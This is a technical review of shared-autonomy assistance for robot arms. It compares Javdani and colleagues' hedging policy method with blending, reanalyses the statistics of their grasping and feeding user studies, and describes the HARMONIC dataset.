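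Javdani and colleagues thought that a robot in shared autonomy didn't need to seek information, because the user's constant commands already provide it. They cite earlier work on robots that handle objects by touch, where the approximation they use, which doesn't plan to gather information, did about as well as methods that do. They also expected that people would find it frustrating if the robot treated them as an oracle or opposed their commands to see how they reacted.

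The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks, because a user who keeps pushing forward in the two-object example leaves the odds even. Hedging partly makes up for this by accident, because moving towards both objects brings the robot to a place where the user's commands better distinguish between them. From the starting position the objects are only 23 degrees apart, so a push to the right is weak evidence. From (0, 0.4) they are 90 degrees apart, and the same push shifts the log odds about 3.6 times as much.

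Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy*, developed a method in which the robot deliberately moves to places where the user's input will reveal more about the goal, and balances this against progress on the task.

### The user's command plus the assistance

It would be easy to think that blending mixes two commands whereas the policy method replaces the user's command with a plan. The policy method also combines them, as a short derivation shows. In the 2015 version, the robot's action alone moved the arm, and the cost included a penalty for departing from the user's command. Near the present pose, a straight-line approximation of the expected remaining cost is accurate enough, so the robot minimises

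$$\lVert a-u\rVert^2 + a\cdot\nabla V_b$$

where $u$ is the motion that direct teleoperation would produce and $\nabla V_b$ is the slope of the expected cost under the current belief. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$a = u - \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla V_b$$

The second term is the assistance $a^*$, up to a constant that sets its strength. In the later version, the user's command and the robot's action both move the arm, and the cost has no penalty. Javdani explains in a footnote that the two versions are identical after linearization, the straight-line approximation used here. In both, the arm executes $u + a^*$.

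Blending and POMDP-based assistance differ mainly in which goals they assist and when they start. Blending executes $(1-\alpha)u + \alpha r$, with $r$ aimed at one goal, while the POMDP action $a^*$ assists towards every goal in proportion to the belief in it, from the start.

Blending reduces the user's command as the robot's share grows, whereas the policy method adds the robot's command to the user's full command. Under the policy method, if the user and the robot each have a top speed of 10 cm per second and nothing limits the total, a user who pushes straight ahead from (0, 0) moves the hand at almost 20 cm per second. If the user lets go, the hand still moves forward at nearly 10 cm per second.

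Keeping the user's whole command doesn't guarantee that the hand moves as the user wants. Suppose the user pulls the joystick straight back to move away from the objects briefly, perhaps to go round something. This is an equally bad move for both goals, so the odds stay even and the robot keeps pushing forward. If the user and the robot have the same top speed, the two commands nearly cancel and the hand barely moves. A blending robot with a low $\alpha$ would have backed away. Hedging therefore pushes hardest where all the listed goals call for the same movement, and a user who wants a different movement there can't change the robot's behaviour by changing its belief.

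The penalty for departing from the user's command doesn't prevent this. After linearization, it limits how much the robot adds, but the robot adds the same amount whether the user pushes with it or against it.

The additive form also weakens one of the arguments against blending. Javdani cites Trautman's warning that averaging two safe commands can cause a collision, and says his method doesn't treat the commands separately because the robot takes the user's command into account when choosing its action. This is true of the general formulation, but in the version people used, the current command affects the assistance almost entirely through the belief about the user's goal, and the cost function doesn't include obstacles. If a user steers left around a box, the assistance can still pull the robot's hand towards the goal behind it.

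In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) searched by computer for many kinds of failure in both methods, varying the environment and the simulated user's actions together. Some of the generated scenarios confirmed what theory had predicted, and others surprised the researchers.

### Users who ignore the assistance

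The assumption that people steer as if they had no assistance affects both the prediction of the goal and the robot's own motion. The robot minimises a cost that describes an unassisted user, so it helps the hand along the kind of path that the person would have taken alone. Javdani points out that this can be a poor choice, because a path that is awkward to steer with a joystick may be easy for the robot. If the user is going to rely on the assistance anyway, the robot could take that path.

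Ideally, he would treat shared autonomy as a cooperative game in which the user learns how the robot helps, the robot learns how the user responds, and the user may teach the robot what help they want. But researchers had only limited models of how people learn in this situation, and solving the game for continuous motion took too much computation for a system that has to respond immediately.

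## The grasping study: faster assistance without a preference for it

In theory, the policy method's main advantage is that the robot can help before it knows which object the user wants. In 2015, Javdani and colleagues tested whether this makes grasping faster and whether people like it. People grasped objects faster and moved the joysticks less with the policy method, but they did not prefer it. Javdani explains in his thesis that they chose grasping because nearly every use of a teleoperated arm involves it, and because it is fairly easy even without assistance.

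### How the study worked

Ten people took part, nine men and one woman. All had experience in robotics, but none had used this system. A canteen, a block and a cup stood on a table in front of the robot in random order. Users steered the arm with a Razer Hydra, a controller with a joystick for each hand. The right joystick moved the robot's hand horizontally, the left one moved it up and down, and a button closed it, so users didn't have to switch control modes. Neither joystick rotated the hand, but under the policy method, the robot rotated it automatically once one object became much more likely than the others to be the user's target.

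Both methods used the same predictor. Under the policy method, the robot helped towards all three objects from the start, even if the user did nothing. Under the blend method, the robot's help depended on a confidence measure from Dragan and Srinivasa's earlier experiments:

$$\text{conf} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the hand to the nearest target and $D$ is a cut-off distance. Beyond $D$, the confidence was zero and the user had no help. At $D/2$, the confidence was 0.5.

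The researchers hypothesized that with the policy method, people would grasp objects faster, use less joystick input, and say more strongly that they preferred it. They based the third hypothesis on earlier findings that people like assistance that saves them time, even if they lose some control.

Users knew the methods only as "method1" and "method2". They first moved the arm without assistance, with no objects on the table. Then they practised grasping each object once with each method, repeating any grasp that failed, and could ask for more practice. In the recorded trials, each user grasped each object once with each method, for six trials per person and 60 in all. The researchers counterbalanced the order of the methods and again had users repeat failed grasps.

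Afterwards, users rated each method from 1 to 7 on whether they felt in control, whether the robot did what they wanted, whether they could accomplish the tasks quickly, and whether they would like to use it. They also rated their preference from 1 (blending) to 7 (the policy method), with 4 as neutral, and explained their choice.

| Measure | Result | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | Shorter with the policy method | F(1,9) = 12.98, p = 0.006 |
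| Total joystick input | Less with the policy method | F(1,9) = 7.76, p = 0.021 |
| Felt in control | Higher with blending | Z = −2.687, p = 0.007 |
| Would like to use it | Blending 4.90 (SD 1.58), policy method 4.10 (SD 1.64) | Not significant |
| Preference, from 1 (blending) to 7 (policy method) | 2.90 (SD 1.76) | Not significant |

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers varied between users.

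### Time and joystick input

The researchers published the completion times as plots without stating the averages, so any figures in seconds are approximate. The box plots in Javdani's thesis have a time axis marked from 5 to 20 seconds, which suggests that most grasps fell in that range. He also plots one grasp with each method for two users. Both users took roughly 14 seconds with blending and 7 or 8 seconds with the policy method. He chose these examples to show how people steered, so they may not represent the typical time saved.

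Ten people were enough to detect the difference because it was large compared with how much it varied from user to user. One measure of this is partial eta squared, the share of the variation that the method explains after the analysis has removed other sources of variation, such as differences between individuals:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{F \cdot df_1}{F \cdot df_1 + df_2}$$

The two numbers in brackets after F are the degrees of freedom, $df_1$ and $df_2$. The effect size for time is 12.98 / (12.98 + 9), or about 0.59, and for joystick input it is about 0.46. Small samples tend to exaggerate it, and a standard correction lowers the values to about 0.55 and 0.40, which are still large.

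It is much clearer that there was a saving than how large it was. When a test compares two methods, the square root of F is the average difference divided by its standard error. For time, this ratio is 3.6, so the 95% interval for the average saving runs from about 37% to 163% of the observed saving. If the observed average saving were 5 seconds, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 8 seconds. The interval for joystick input is wider, from 19% to 181%.

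The evidence on joystick input is also more sensitive to the correction for multiple comparisons. The results for time and input are both significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure that the researchers used. Under the stricter Holm-Bonferroni procedure, the result for time is still clearly significant, but the result for input is significant only if "would like to use it" and "preference" count as a single test. If they count separately, there are four tests, and the p-value for input, 0.021, is above the threshold of 0.017.

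Discarding the failed grasps probably made little difference. Each method had two failures in 32 attempts, one because the user closed the hand too early and one because the user knocked the object over. The policy method was faster and doesn't seem to have made grasps less reliable, although 32 attempts per method are too few to reveal a small difference.

Javdani and colleagues also observed that the policy method saved the most time on trials that took longest with blending. This could partly be an artefact of their plot, which has the blend time on one axis and the blend time minus the policy time on the other. If every grasp took either 8 or 16 seconds at random with either method, the policy method would average 12 seconds. It would then appear to save 4 seconds on average when the blend trial took 16 seconds, and to lose 4 seconds when it took 8. The saving would seem to grow with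 the blend time even though the methods were equally fast. The plot is therefore weak evidence that the policy method helps most with difficult grasps.

### Feeling in control

Users felt more in control with blending, and this was the clearest difference in the survey. The 2015 paper shows it only in a plot, but Javdani and colleagues give the test result in the later paper. If they used the same signed-rank test as for the question about liking each method, Z would be about −2.8 if all ten users had rated blending higher, so the reported Z of −2.687 would mean that nearly all of them did. The result remains significant after correcting for all five survey questions.

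In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) found a similar effect when 24 people from a broad population grasped objects with a Kinova arm. As the robot's share of the blended command rose, people performed better but felt less sense of agency, the sense that their own actions controlled events. The robot already knew the goal, and the arm moved only while the user moved the joystick. More help can evidently make people feel less in control even if the robot never guesses wrong or moves on its own.

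Users in the 2015 study recognised that they could finish the tasks more quickly with the policy method. They rated the two methods more similarly on whether the robot did what they wanted than on whether they felt in control. Javdani and colleagues infer that some users felt the robot moved as they intended even though they didn't feel in control.

### Did users prefer blending?

In the abstract of their 2015 paper, Javdani and colleagues describe users as "mixed in their assessment", and in the introduction to the later paper they report no statistical difference in preference. Elsewhere in the 2015 paper they describe a trend towards blending, which is easy to misread as a finding that users preferred it.

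A rough 95% interval shows how far the trend can be trusted. With ten people, the standard error of the average preference is 1.76 / √10, or about 0.56, and the interval extends 2.26 standard errors to either side:

$$2.90 \pm 2.26 \times 0.56 \approx 1.6 \text{ to } 4.2$$

This calculation treats the seven-point scale as continuous and the answers as normally distributed, so the limits are only approximate. The interval includes the neutral value of 4, so similar users might have no preference on average. But nearly all of it lies on the blending side, which makes a substantial average preference for the policy method unlikely. The study is stronger evidence against the researchers' third hypothesis than for the opposite conclusion.

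A t-test on the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.08, close enough to the significance threshold for the choice of test to matter. For this question, the researchers report a rank-sum test, which normally compares two separate groups. A signed-rank test is the usual way to compare one group with a fixed value such as 4.

Even if the true average were 2.90, with the same spread of answers, a study of ten people would detect the preference only about 42% of the time. A study would need about 23 people to detect it 80% of the time.

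Users also disagreed more than the average suggests. Some preferred the policy method and let the robot do most of the task, while those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's assistance. Ratings of whether users would like to use each method were closer together, and the policy method's average of 4.10 was almost exactly neutral.

The researchers were surprised that more users did not prefer the faster method. They pointed out that users in the study by Kim and colleagues had preferred manual control, but completion times in that study had been indistinguishable.

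### What users said

One user said the policy method took more practice but made things a little faster once they had learned it. The same user still disliked the feeling that it had "a mind of its own". Another complained that it "did things that I was not expecting", which led to unplanned motion. Users also said they had to compensate for the assistance in their own commands, so they used some of their joystick input under the policy method to correct the robot, even though their total input was lower.

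One user disliked the policy method at first but began to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved, and thought more experience might strengthen that preference. Javdani and colleagues suggest that more training or an explanation of the method could have changed people's opinions. They also suggest adapting the assistance to each user. Individual users' remarks can't show how common each reaction was.

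### Limits of the study

Users had little time to get used to either method. Apart from repeats and optional practice, each person made six grasps with each method, three in training and three in the recorded trials. At roughly 7 to 14 seconds per grasp, they spent only about a minute steering with each method before giving their opinion. If the policy method takes longer to learn, as two of the comments suggest, the study may have underestimated its speed and appeal.

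*Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a study of shared control for navigation, contains a similar hint. Three participants said that one of the baselines, which appears to have used hindsight optimization, took longer to master but might become their favourite with practice. Testing whether practice changes preferences would require people to use both methods over many sessions, since they might also get better at using blending.

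Users could also tell the methods apart almost immediately, even though the researchers didn't reveal which came first, because only the policy method helped from the starting pose. This difference would be hard to hide, since the study was testing early help. People with a background in robotics might have guessed which method was new, then tried harder with it or rated it more generously. That could have exaggerated the difference in speed, but it wouldn't explain why users' opinions leaned towards blending.

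The sample was small, though not unusually so. Hagenow and colleagues found a median of ten participants among recent shared-control studies with more than two participants. They note that small studies often recruited experts such as surgeons, the natural users of a surgical robot. Experience in robotics is less relevant to an assistive arm, whose users may find a joystick physically difficult to operate. The participants in the grasping study may have needed less help than those users would, and so had less reason to give up control for speed.

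The study also had no direct teleoperation condition, so it can't show whether either method was better than no assistance. The two joysticks made grasping much easier than it is with an ordinary assistive arm. If people accept strong help more readily when a task is hard, as the experiment by Dragan and colleagues suggests, the policy method had little chance to benefit from that in this study.

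## The feeding study: faster assistance that users preferred

After the grasping study, Javdani and colleagues tried a harder task with more participants and two more methods. People steered an assistive arm to spear bites of food, and this time they preferred the policy method to blending, although they again felt less in control with it. The experiment appears in the later of the team's two papers, a 2018 journal article. The team chose eating because earlier research had identified it as one of the most important tasks for assistive arms, and because people who own such arms rarely try to eat with them.

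### How the study worked

Participants sat in front of a plate with three bites of food. A Kinova Mico, a commercially available assistive arm, held the fork. Participants steered it with a two-axis joystick and pressed a button to cycle through three modes. The first moved the fork horizontally, the second moved it up and down and turned it about the vertical axis (yaw), and the third controlled pitch and roll. *Eye-Hand Behavior in Human-Robot Shared Manipulation* (Aronson, Santini and colleagues, 2018), which analyses eye-tracking recordings from the same experiment, describes these modes in detail.

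The robot did much of each trial by itself. It first moved to a pose where its wrist camera could locate the bites. Meanwhile, the user said aloud which bite they wanted, so that the researchers could check later whether they got it. The user then steered the fork directly above that bite and held down the mode button. The robot moved the fork straight down to table height, which speared the bite if the alignment was good, and then served it.

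The methods differed only in the alignment step, which was the hard part of the task and the step the researchers measured. The fork started about 30 cm above the plate, and the user had to move it over the food and rotate it until the tip pointed down.

Each participant used four methods, which the researchers ranked from least to most assistance: direct teleoperation, the blend method, the policy method and full autonomy. Under full autonomy, the robot picked a bite at random and aligned the fork without any input from the user. The researchers predicted that with more assistance, people would be faster and more successful with less effort, but would feel less in control. They also predicted that people would prefer more assistance on a task this difficult.

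The researchers recruited 23 able-bodied people from the local community, 12 women and 11 men aged 19 to 59. Everyone practised direct teleoperation for five minutes, then made five attempts with each method, for 20 trials per person. The researchers counterbalanced the order of the methods and called them only "method 1", "method 2" and so on. They did tell participants that the robot might help or take over completely.

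After using each method, users rated the four statements from the grasping study and a new one, "My goals were perceived accurately". At the end, they ranked all four methods. For time, mode switches and joystick input, the researchers averaged each user's five trials with a method, so each user contributed one value per method.

### Speed, effort and success

The table gives the p-values for the main comparisons, after a Holm-Bonferroni correction for testing all six pairs of methods. A dash means the difference was not significant.

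| Measure | Policy and blend | Policy and direct | Blend and direct | Policy and autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Policy higher, 0.0498 | Policy higher, 0.021 | – | – |
| Time | Policy faster, < 0.001 | Policy faster, < 0.001 | – | Autonomy faster, 0.001 |
| Mode switches | Fewer with policy, < 0.001 | Fewer with policy, < 0.001 | – | – |
| Joystick input | Less with policy, < 0.001 | Less with policy, < 0.001 | Less with blend, 0.026 or 0.004 | Less with autonomy, < 0.001 |
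| Felt in control | Blend higher, < 0.001 | Direct higher, 0.008 | Direct higher, 0.002 | Policy higher, < 0.001 |
| Felt quick | Policy higher, 0.010 | Policy higher, 0.043 | – | – |
| Would like to use it | Policy higher, 0.012 | – | – | – |
| Ranking | Policy higher, 0.006 | – | – | – |

The policy method beat blending on all four objective measures. Alignment took an average of 18.5 seconds with the policy method. With blending, the robot took an average of 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to help. It gave no help for 69% of the alignment time, which suggests that alignment with blending took about 43 seconds on average, though this figure is rough because it comes from dividing one average by another. The proportional saving over a whole bite would be smaller, since the robot also had to find, spear and serve the food under every method.

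Eight of 22 users never switched modes with the policy method, and the recordings that Aronson and colleagues analysed suggest this was because the robot did most of the rotating and lowering. Users steered almost entirely in the horizontal mode, choosing a bite by moving the fork across the plate. With direct teleoperation, they steered more evenly in all six directions.

The evidence on success is weaker. The p-value of 0.0498 is barely below the threshold, but that is after a strict correction. Holm-Bonferroni multiplies the second-smallest of six p-values by five, so the uncorrected value was probably about 0.01. A reader interested only in policy against blend could reasonably use the lower figure. A bigger concern is that five attempts allow only six possible success rates, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. The analysis of variance assumes measurements that vary more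 smoothly, so a result this close to the threshold shouldn't carry much weight.

The choice among the four methods also had a smaller effect on success than on time. By the partial eta squared formula used for the grasping study, it explains about 67% of the remaining variation in time and 18% of the remaining variation in success.

The researchers plotted the success rates without giving the averages, but they mention that 19 users failed at least once with direct teleoperation. With 22 users and five attempts each, its success rate can't have been above about 83%.

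Blending reduced joystick input compared with direct teleoperation, which gives no assistance, but success, time and mode switches didn't differ significantly. This surprised the researchers, because blending had done well in earlier studies. They thought blending helped little because the robot usually became confident only after the user had finished the hardest part, turning the fork. One user said of blending that "most of the hard work was done by me".

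Full autonomy was the fastest method, but its success rate isn't strictly comparable with those of the other methods. The researchers didn't ask users to name a bite in that condition, so success can only have meant spearing the bite the robot had picked. A user with a favourite bite would have got it about one time in three. Even by this easier standard, autonomy had a slightly lower average success rate than the policy method, though the difference wasn't significant.

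### What users preferred

Users liked the policy method more than blending and ranked it higher, even though they felt less in control with it. They also thought, correctly, that it was quicker. The researchers give a possible reason for the preference, which is that the policy method spared users the tedious work of rotating the fork. One user commented that "having help earlier with fork orientation was best".

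Users felt less in control with each step up in assistance, from direct teleoperation to blending, the policy method and autonomy, and all six pairs of methods differed significantly. But no two methods differed significantly on whether the robot did what users wanted or perceived their goals accurately.

The preference for the policy method was significant only against blending. Neither the liking ratings nor the rankings showed a significant preference for it over direct teleoperation. Since the study detected a large preference over blending, it had a reasonable chance of detecting a large one over direct teleoperation, but it could have missed a smaller one.

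The rankings don't fit well with the hypothesis that people prefer methods with more assistance, though Javdani and colleagues count them as support for it. Blending provides more assistance than direct teleoperation, but users ranked it lowest and liked it least, on average, of the four methods. They also ranked direct teleoperation above full autonomy on average, though not significantly, despite being slower and working much harder with it. The data support the narrower conclusion that people preferred the policy method's assistance to blending's on this task.

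Users also disagreed with each other a good deal. The researchers compared the rankings with Friedman's test, which checks whether some methods consistently rank higher than others. Its statistic, $\chi^2$, can be converted into Kendall's $W$, which is 0 if users' rankings have nothing in common and 1 if everyone ranks the methods identically:

$$W = \frac{\chi^2}{n(k-1)} = \frac{10.31}{22 \times 3} \approx 0.16$$

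Here $n$ is the number of users and $k$ is the number of methods. A value of 0.16 means that the agreement was statistically significant but weak (p = 0.016). Many users must have ranked the methods quite differently from the average.

Opinions of autonomy were especially varied. It was the fastest method, but users didn't rate it as significantly quicker than any other. Many disliked being unable to choose their food. One user called it the fastest and easiest method but complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted", and another said it "made me feel inadequate".

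The first of these complaints is about the choice of food, and the second may be about losing control of the arm. The experiment can't separate the two, because users lost both under autonomy. A robot that asked users which bite they wanted and then did everything itself might have been much more popular. Users' low opinion of autonomy is therefore weak evidence of how much people value steering for its own sake.

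### Correcting the robot's aim

A bite of food is small, so the fork has to be in almost exactly the right place before it comes down. Sometimes the camera located a bite slightly inaccurately, or the arm moved slightly off target, and users could not correct these errors under full autonomy. Javdani and colleagues think the policy method had a slightly higher average success rate because its users could make small adjustments at the end.

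But the policy method also made those adjustments difficult. The robot kept moving the fork back to where it had detected the food, against the user's commands. This happens because the cost function reduces assistance near a target but brings it to zero only at the detected location. If that location is wrong, the assistance still pulls the fork away from the real bite.

Suppose the robot's top assisting speed is 10 cm per second, its assistance begins to weaken 10 cm from the target, and the detected location is 2 cm away from the real bite. Once the robot has identified with near certainty which bite the user wants, it pulls a fork that is over the real bite towards the detected location at 2 cm per second. The user has to keep pushing the other way to hold the fork still. If they let go of the stick for half a second while holding down the button to start the spearing motion, the fork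 drifts about 0.8 cm off the food.

Some users managed to correct the position anyway. The researchers suggest that the robot should detect these corrections and reduce its assistance. They discuss the problem only for the policy method, but blending should have it too, because with the distance-based confidence measure, blending gives the robot its largest share of control right beside a detected target, where the user needs to overrule it.

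The robot can be right about which bite the user wants but wrong about where it is. A better predictor of the user's intentions wouldn't help, and the belief over goals doesn't represent uncertainty about the bite's location.

### Whom users blamed for failures

The comments also show how users explained failed attempts. Eight users failed to get a bite in at least one autonomous trial, and five of them commented on the algorithm's failure. Of the 19 users who failed at least once with teleoperation, only two commented on their own performance. Others said that the system "seemed off for some reason" or "did not do what I intended", although the robot was only following their commands. One user blamed their viewpoint and another blamed the joystick.

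With the policy and blend methods, users did not blame the system for failures such as a misplaced fork. Javdani and colleagues suggest that people were less inclined to blame it because they had some control over the motion. They also conclude that people are more likely to penalise autonomy for its shortcomings than to penalise their own control.

The published counts don't establish that second conclusion. The autonomy figure is the number of users who blamed the algorithm, but the teleoperation figure is the number who blamed themselves. A fair comparison would need the number who blamed the system after failing with teleoperation, which the researchers don't report. Their examples suggest that this was common. The comments were also optional, so a user who silently blamed themselves wouldn't appear in either count.

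The contrast with the two shared methods is more interesting, because it suggests that users might tolerate more mistakes from a robot if they help control its motion. Testing this properly would require asking users directly about responsibility after each failure.

### Inconsistencies in the published results

A few of the published numbers don't match. Most visibly, the p-value for the difference in joystick input between blending and direct teleoperation is 0.026 in the text and 0.004 in the table. Javdani's thesis has the same mismatch, and a plot there marks one comparison of joystick input as significant at the 0.01 level, which fits the table. The two numbers may come from different corrections. An uncorrected value of 0.0043 would stay the same under Holm-Bonferroni, because it is the largest of the six p-values, but a plain Bonferroni correction would multiply it by six and give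 0.026. Blending significantly reduced joystick input with either p-value.

The number of participants is also unclear. Javdani and colleagues say they recruited 23 people, then excluded one who hadn't understood the instructions and left out another person's blend trials and final ranking because one of the robot's fingers broke. That would leave 21 people with complete data, but the degrees of freedom in the analysis imply 22.

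Aronson and colleagues report 24 participants, 13 women and 11 men, with one excluded. If that is right, the numbers add up, because removing that person and the one without blend data leaves 22. Four methods can also be ordered in exactly 24 ways, so 24 participants would have allowed the researchers to use every order once. Most likely, the figure of 23 already leaves out the excluded participant.

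The last discrepancy concerns the feeling of control. The researchers report a Friedman statistic of 15.44 with p < 0.001, but that statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0015. The statistic also seems low given that all six pairs of methods differed significantly, several at p < 0.001. The finding that assistance reduced the feeling of control is still plausible, since the grasping study found the same thing, but the exact p-values for the individual pairs deserve some caution.

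### Limits of the study

All the participants were able-bodied. People who find a button hard to press might gain more from a method that greatly reduces mode switching. But people who use such an arm every day have far more practice steering it than anyone in this study, and some might still prefer direct teleoperation, as the expert user in the study by Zhou and colleagues did.

The experiment was also short. At 18.5 seconds per alignment, a typical user steered with the policy method for only about a minute and a half before rating it. Users had practised only with direct teleoperation, which feels the same as blending until the robot begins to help. This probably favoured blending, if it favoured either method, so lack of practice doesn't explain why the policy method did better. But a single session can't show whether people would still prefer the policy method after weeks of meals,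 or tire of correcting its aim.

The researchers compared their own method with an older one, and they chose the task, the cost function and the confidence measure that determined when blending began to help. Hiding the methods' names from participants doesn't remove the influence of those choices. The team understood blending from Srinivasa's earlier work on it, but a study by an independent group that tuned both methods for the task would provide stronger evidence.

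### Eye-tracking data and the HARMONIC dataset

Users wore an eye tracker throughout the experiment, although the robot did not use its data. Aronson and colleagues analysed the recordings to learn how people look at a task when they share control of a robot. Because many recordings were of poor quality, the researchers kept only 155 trials (36%), from 16 people.

The study measured pupil size, which gives some indication of mental effort because pupils tend to widen when people think harder. Users' pupils were wider when they were moving the joystick than when they weren't (F(1,8) = 9.231, p = 0.016), but pupil size did not differ significantly between direct teleoperation, blending and the policy method (F(2,16) = 0.434, p = 0.655).

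Steering may take about the same concentration under each method, and the policy method may save effort by reducing how long people have to steer. But judging by the degrees of freedom, this analysis included only nine people, so it could easily have missed a difference. Aronson and colleagues also warn that blinking and the angle of the eye may have affected the measurements.

The recordings show that in 76% of trials, users glanced at the bite they wanted before they moved the robot. A robot that could interpret these glances might identify the goal before the user first pushed the joystick, which would help blending most.

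The public HARMONIC dataset comes from different participants than this study, though the two are easy to confuse. *HARMONIC* (Newman, Aronson and colleagues, 2018) describes 480 trials in which 24 people used a Kinova Mico to spear marshmallows. As in the feeding study, the joystick had three modes, and each person completed five trials in each of four conditions. The feeding study included people up to 59, whereas HARMONIC's oldest participant was between 41 and 45, and its researchers excluded anyone who had used the arm in similar studies.

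The conditions were different as well. HARMONIC has no blend method, so nobody can use it to check the comparison between policy and blend. Instead, Newman and colleagues varied the strength of POMDP-based assistance:

$$a_{\text{applied}} = (1-\gamma)\,u + \gamma\,a$$

Here $u$ is the user's command, $a$ is the assistance and $\gamma$ is the robot's share, set to 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The formula has the same form as the arbitration rule for blending, but $a$ still helps with every plausible goal and $\gamma$ doesn't depend on the robot's confidence. At $\gamma = 1$ the robot controlled all the motion but still used the joystick input to infer which marshmallow the person wanted. This avoids the main complaint about autonomy in the feeding study, that users had no say in what they ate.

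Newman and colleagues also changed the algorithm, because the original could settle on one goal even if the user never touched the joystick. If the robot brings the fork close to one bite and the user does nothing, the original predictor can treat this as lingering and raise its belief in that bite. The robot may therefore have chosen for some users of the policy method in the feeding study. The researchers would have counted a wrong bite as a failure, so these choices can't have inflated the success rate much, but they could have contributed to the low joystick input.

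The HARMONIC recordings include joystick commands, eye movements, the arm's position and the robot's belief in each goal at every moment, so other researchers can use them to study how people respond to stronger or weaker assistance. The participants also ranked the four conditions, but Newman and colleagues don't report the rankings.

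## Whether the speed advantage comes from hedging or from the comparison

Javdani and colleagues credit hedging for the time people saved with the policy method in both joystick studies. But the methods also differed in when they could begin to help and in how they combined the robot's command with the user's. Those differences could have saved time even if the robot had known the goal from the start.

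### When the blend method begins to help

The blend method calculates confidence as $\max(0, 1 - d/D)$, where $d$ is the hand's distance from the nearest target and $D$ is a cut-off. This rule doesn't use the belief. Javdani and colleagues were using an established baseline, but Dragan and Srinivasa had wanted arbitration to depend on confidence in the prediction, and distance is only a rough substitute for that.

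The published papers don't include the value of $D$. Suppose it was 0.3 m in the earlier example, where two objects lie half a metre ahead of the hand and 10 cm to either side. At the start, the hand is 0.51 m from both objects, so the confidence is 0. After the hand moves 0.4 m forward, it is 0.14 m from both, and the confidence is 0.53. The table compares this distance-based confidence with one calculated from the belief, as the difference between the two goals' probabilities, and with the policy method's forward assistance.

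| Position of the hand | Belief in the right object | Confidence from distance | Confidence from belief | Forward assistance, policy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| (0, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| (0, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.71 |
| (0, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The distance rule can give too little help or too much. At the starting position, the robot gives no help even when it has fairly good evidence of the goal, with odds of 80/20. Close to the objects, it would take about half the control and head for one of them even when the odds are even and it cannot tell which one the user wants.

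Hedging has a clear advantage only at the start, when the odds are even and a blending robot wouldn't help under either measure of confidence. When the odds have shifted to 80/20 and the hand is still far away, the policy method is ahead of the distance rule partly because the rule doesn't use the evidence that shifted the odds.

The delay also depends on $D$. If $D$ were 1 m, the confidence at the starting position would be 0.49, and a blending robot would help from the start. The blending robot in the grasping study gave no help from the starting pose, so the hand must have begun at least $D$ away from every object. A larger $D$ would have removed the delay, but the robot would have guessed at a goal more often.

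### The 29.4-second wait in the feeding study

In the feeding study, users waited 29.4 seconds on average for the blend method to start helping, but needed only 18.5 seconds to complete the whole alignment with the policy method. The blend method would therefore have been about 11 seconds slower even if it had finished the alignment the instant it started helping.

It isn't clear what caused the wait. In their later paper, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues attribute it to the predictor being unsure which bite the user wanted. But the confidence rule stated in the paper uses distance, so a robot following it would have withheld help from a distant user however sure the predictor was.

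If the robot used the distance rule, people took 29.4 seconds to bring the fork within $D$ of a bite, and a larger $D$ would have shortened the wait. If the robot based its confidence on the belief, people's commands remained ambiguous for 29.4 seconds, and the result is much better evidence for hedging. The fork started only about 30 cm above the plate, so under the distance rule $D$ was probably quite small, or people kept the fork high while they turned it. The distance may also have included the angle the fork still had to turn, which would have kept the confidence low until the fork was nearly aligned.

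Either rule can explain why people had to turn the fork by themselves. Turning it in place doesn't bring it closer to any bite, and it gives little evidence of which bite the user wants, because the tip has to point down for all of them. For the same reason, the robot could turn the fork straight away under the policy method. This helped with every goal, and turning the fork was the hardest part of the task.

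However, a robot doesn't need a belief over goals to point the fork down. A much simpler robot could do this at the start of every trial and leave the user to position the fork, which would also have spared users much of the mode switching. The study didn't test such a robot, so it can't show how much of the time saved on this task depended on reasoning about the user's goal.

### Adding commands and averaging them

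The policy method adds the user's and the robot's commands, so it can move the hand faster than either command would alone, which blending can't do because it averages them.

Suppose there is only one possible goal, an object 51 cm away. The user steers straight towards it, and the user and robot can each command up to 10 cm per second. With blending, the hand moves at 10 cm per second whatever the robot's share of control, and arrives after 5.1 seconds. With the policy method, the hand moves at 20 cm per second until it is 10 cm from the object, then slows as the assistance fades, and arrives after about 2.7 seconds. The policy method takes little more than half the time, even though there is no uncertainty to hedge against.

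This source may have saved less time in practice, because the robot's software may have limited the total speed and some people eased off the joystick once they noticed that the robot was doing the work. It probably mattered more in the grasping study, where most of the task was reaching across a table, than in the feeding study, where turning the fork and switching modes took much of the time.

The grasping study also contains some direct evidence that hedging saved effort. Javdani and colleagues plot the commands of one user who never pushed the joystick along one axis of the robot's motion in any of the three trials with the policy method. The assistance always moved the hand towards all three objects along that axis, so the user only had to steer in the other directions. This is how hedging should work, but the evidence comes from only one user, whom the researchers chose as an example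 of someone who preferred the policy method.

### Stronger versions of blending

A fairer comparison would use a predict-then-blend method that computes its confidence from a belief, meaning a probability for each goal. Jain and Argall (2018) developed a predictor that could supply this belief. It updates the probabilities with every new observation, combines several kinds of evidence about the user's intent, and has an adjustable setting for how reliably the user chooses efficient commands. In a study with novice users, it predicted goals better than existing methods.

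The rationality setting determines how much each command changes the robot's belief about the user's goal. In the earlier example with a cup and a block, one push to the left raised the belief in the cup from 0.50 to 0.73. The same push would raise it to 0.88 if the rationality were doubled, and to only 0.62 if the rationality were halved. A designer could use the lower setting for someone whose hand shakes, so that one stray push doesn't commit the robot to the wrong object.

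With the original setting, the difference between the two beliefs is 0.46 after one push to the left, 0.76 after two and 0.91 after three. A robot that used this difference as its share of control would do nearly half the steering after the first push, however far away the cup was, while with the distance rule it might still do nothing. But if the user pushed straight ahead, the difference would stay at zero, and only a method that hedged could help.

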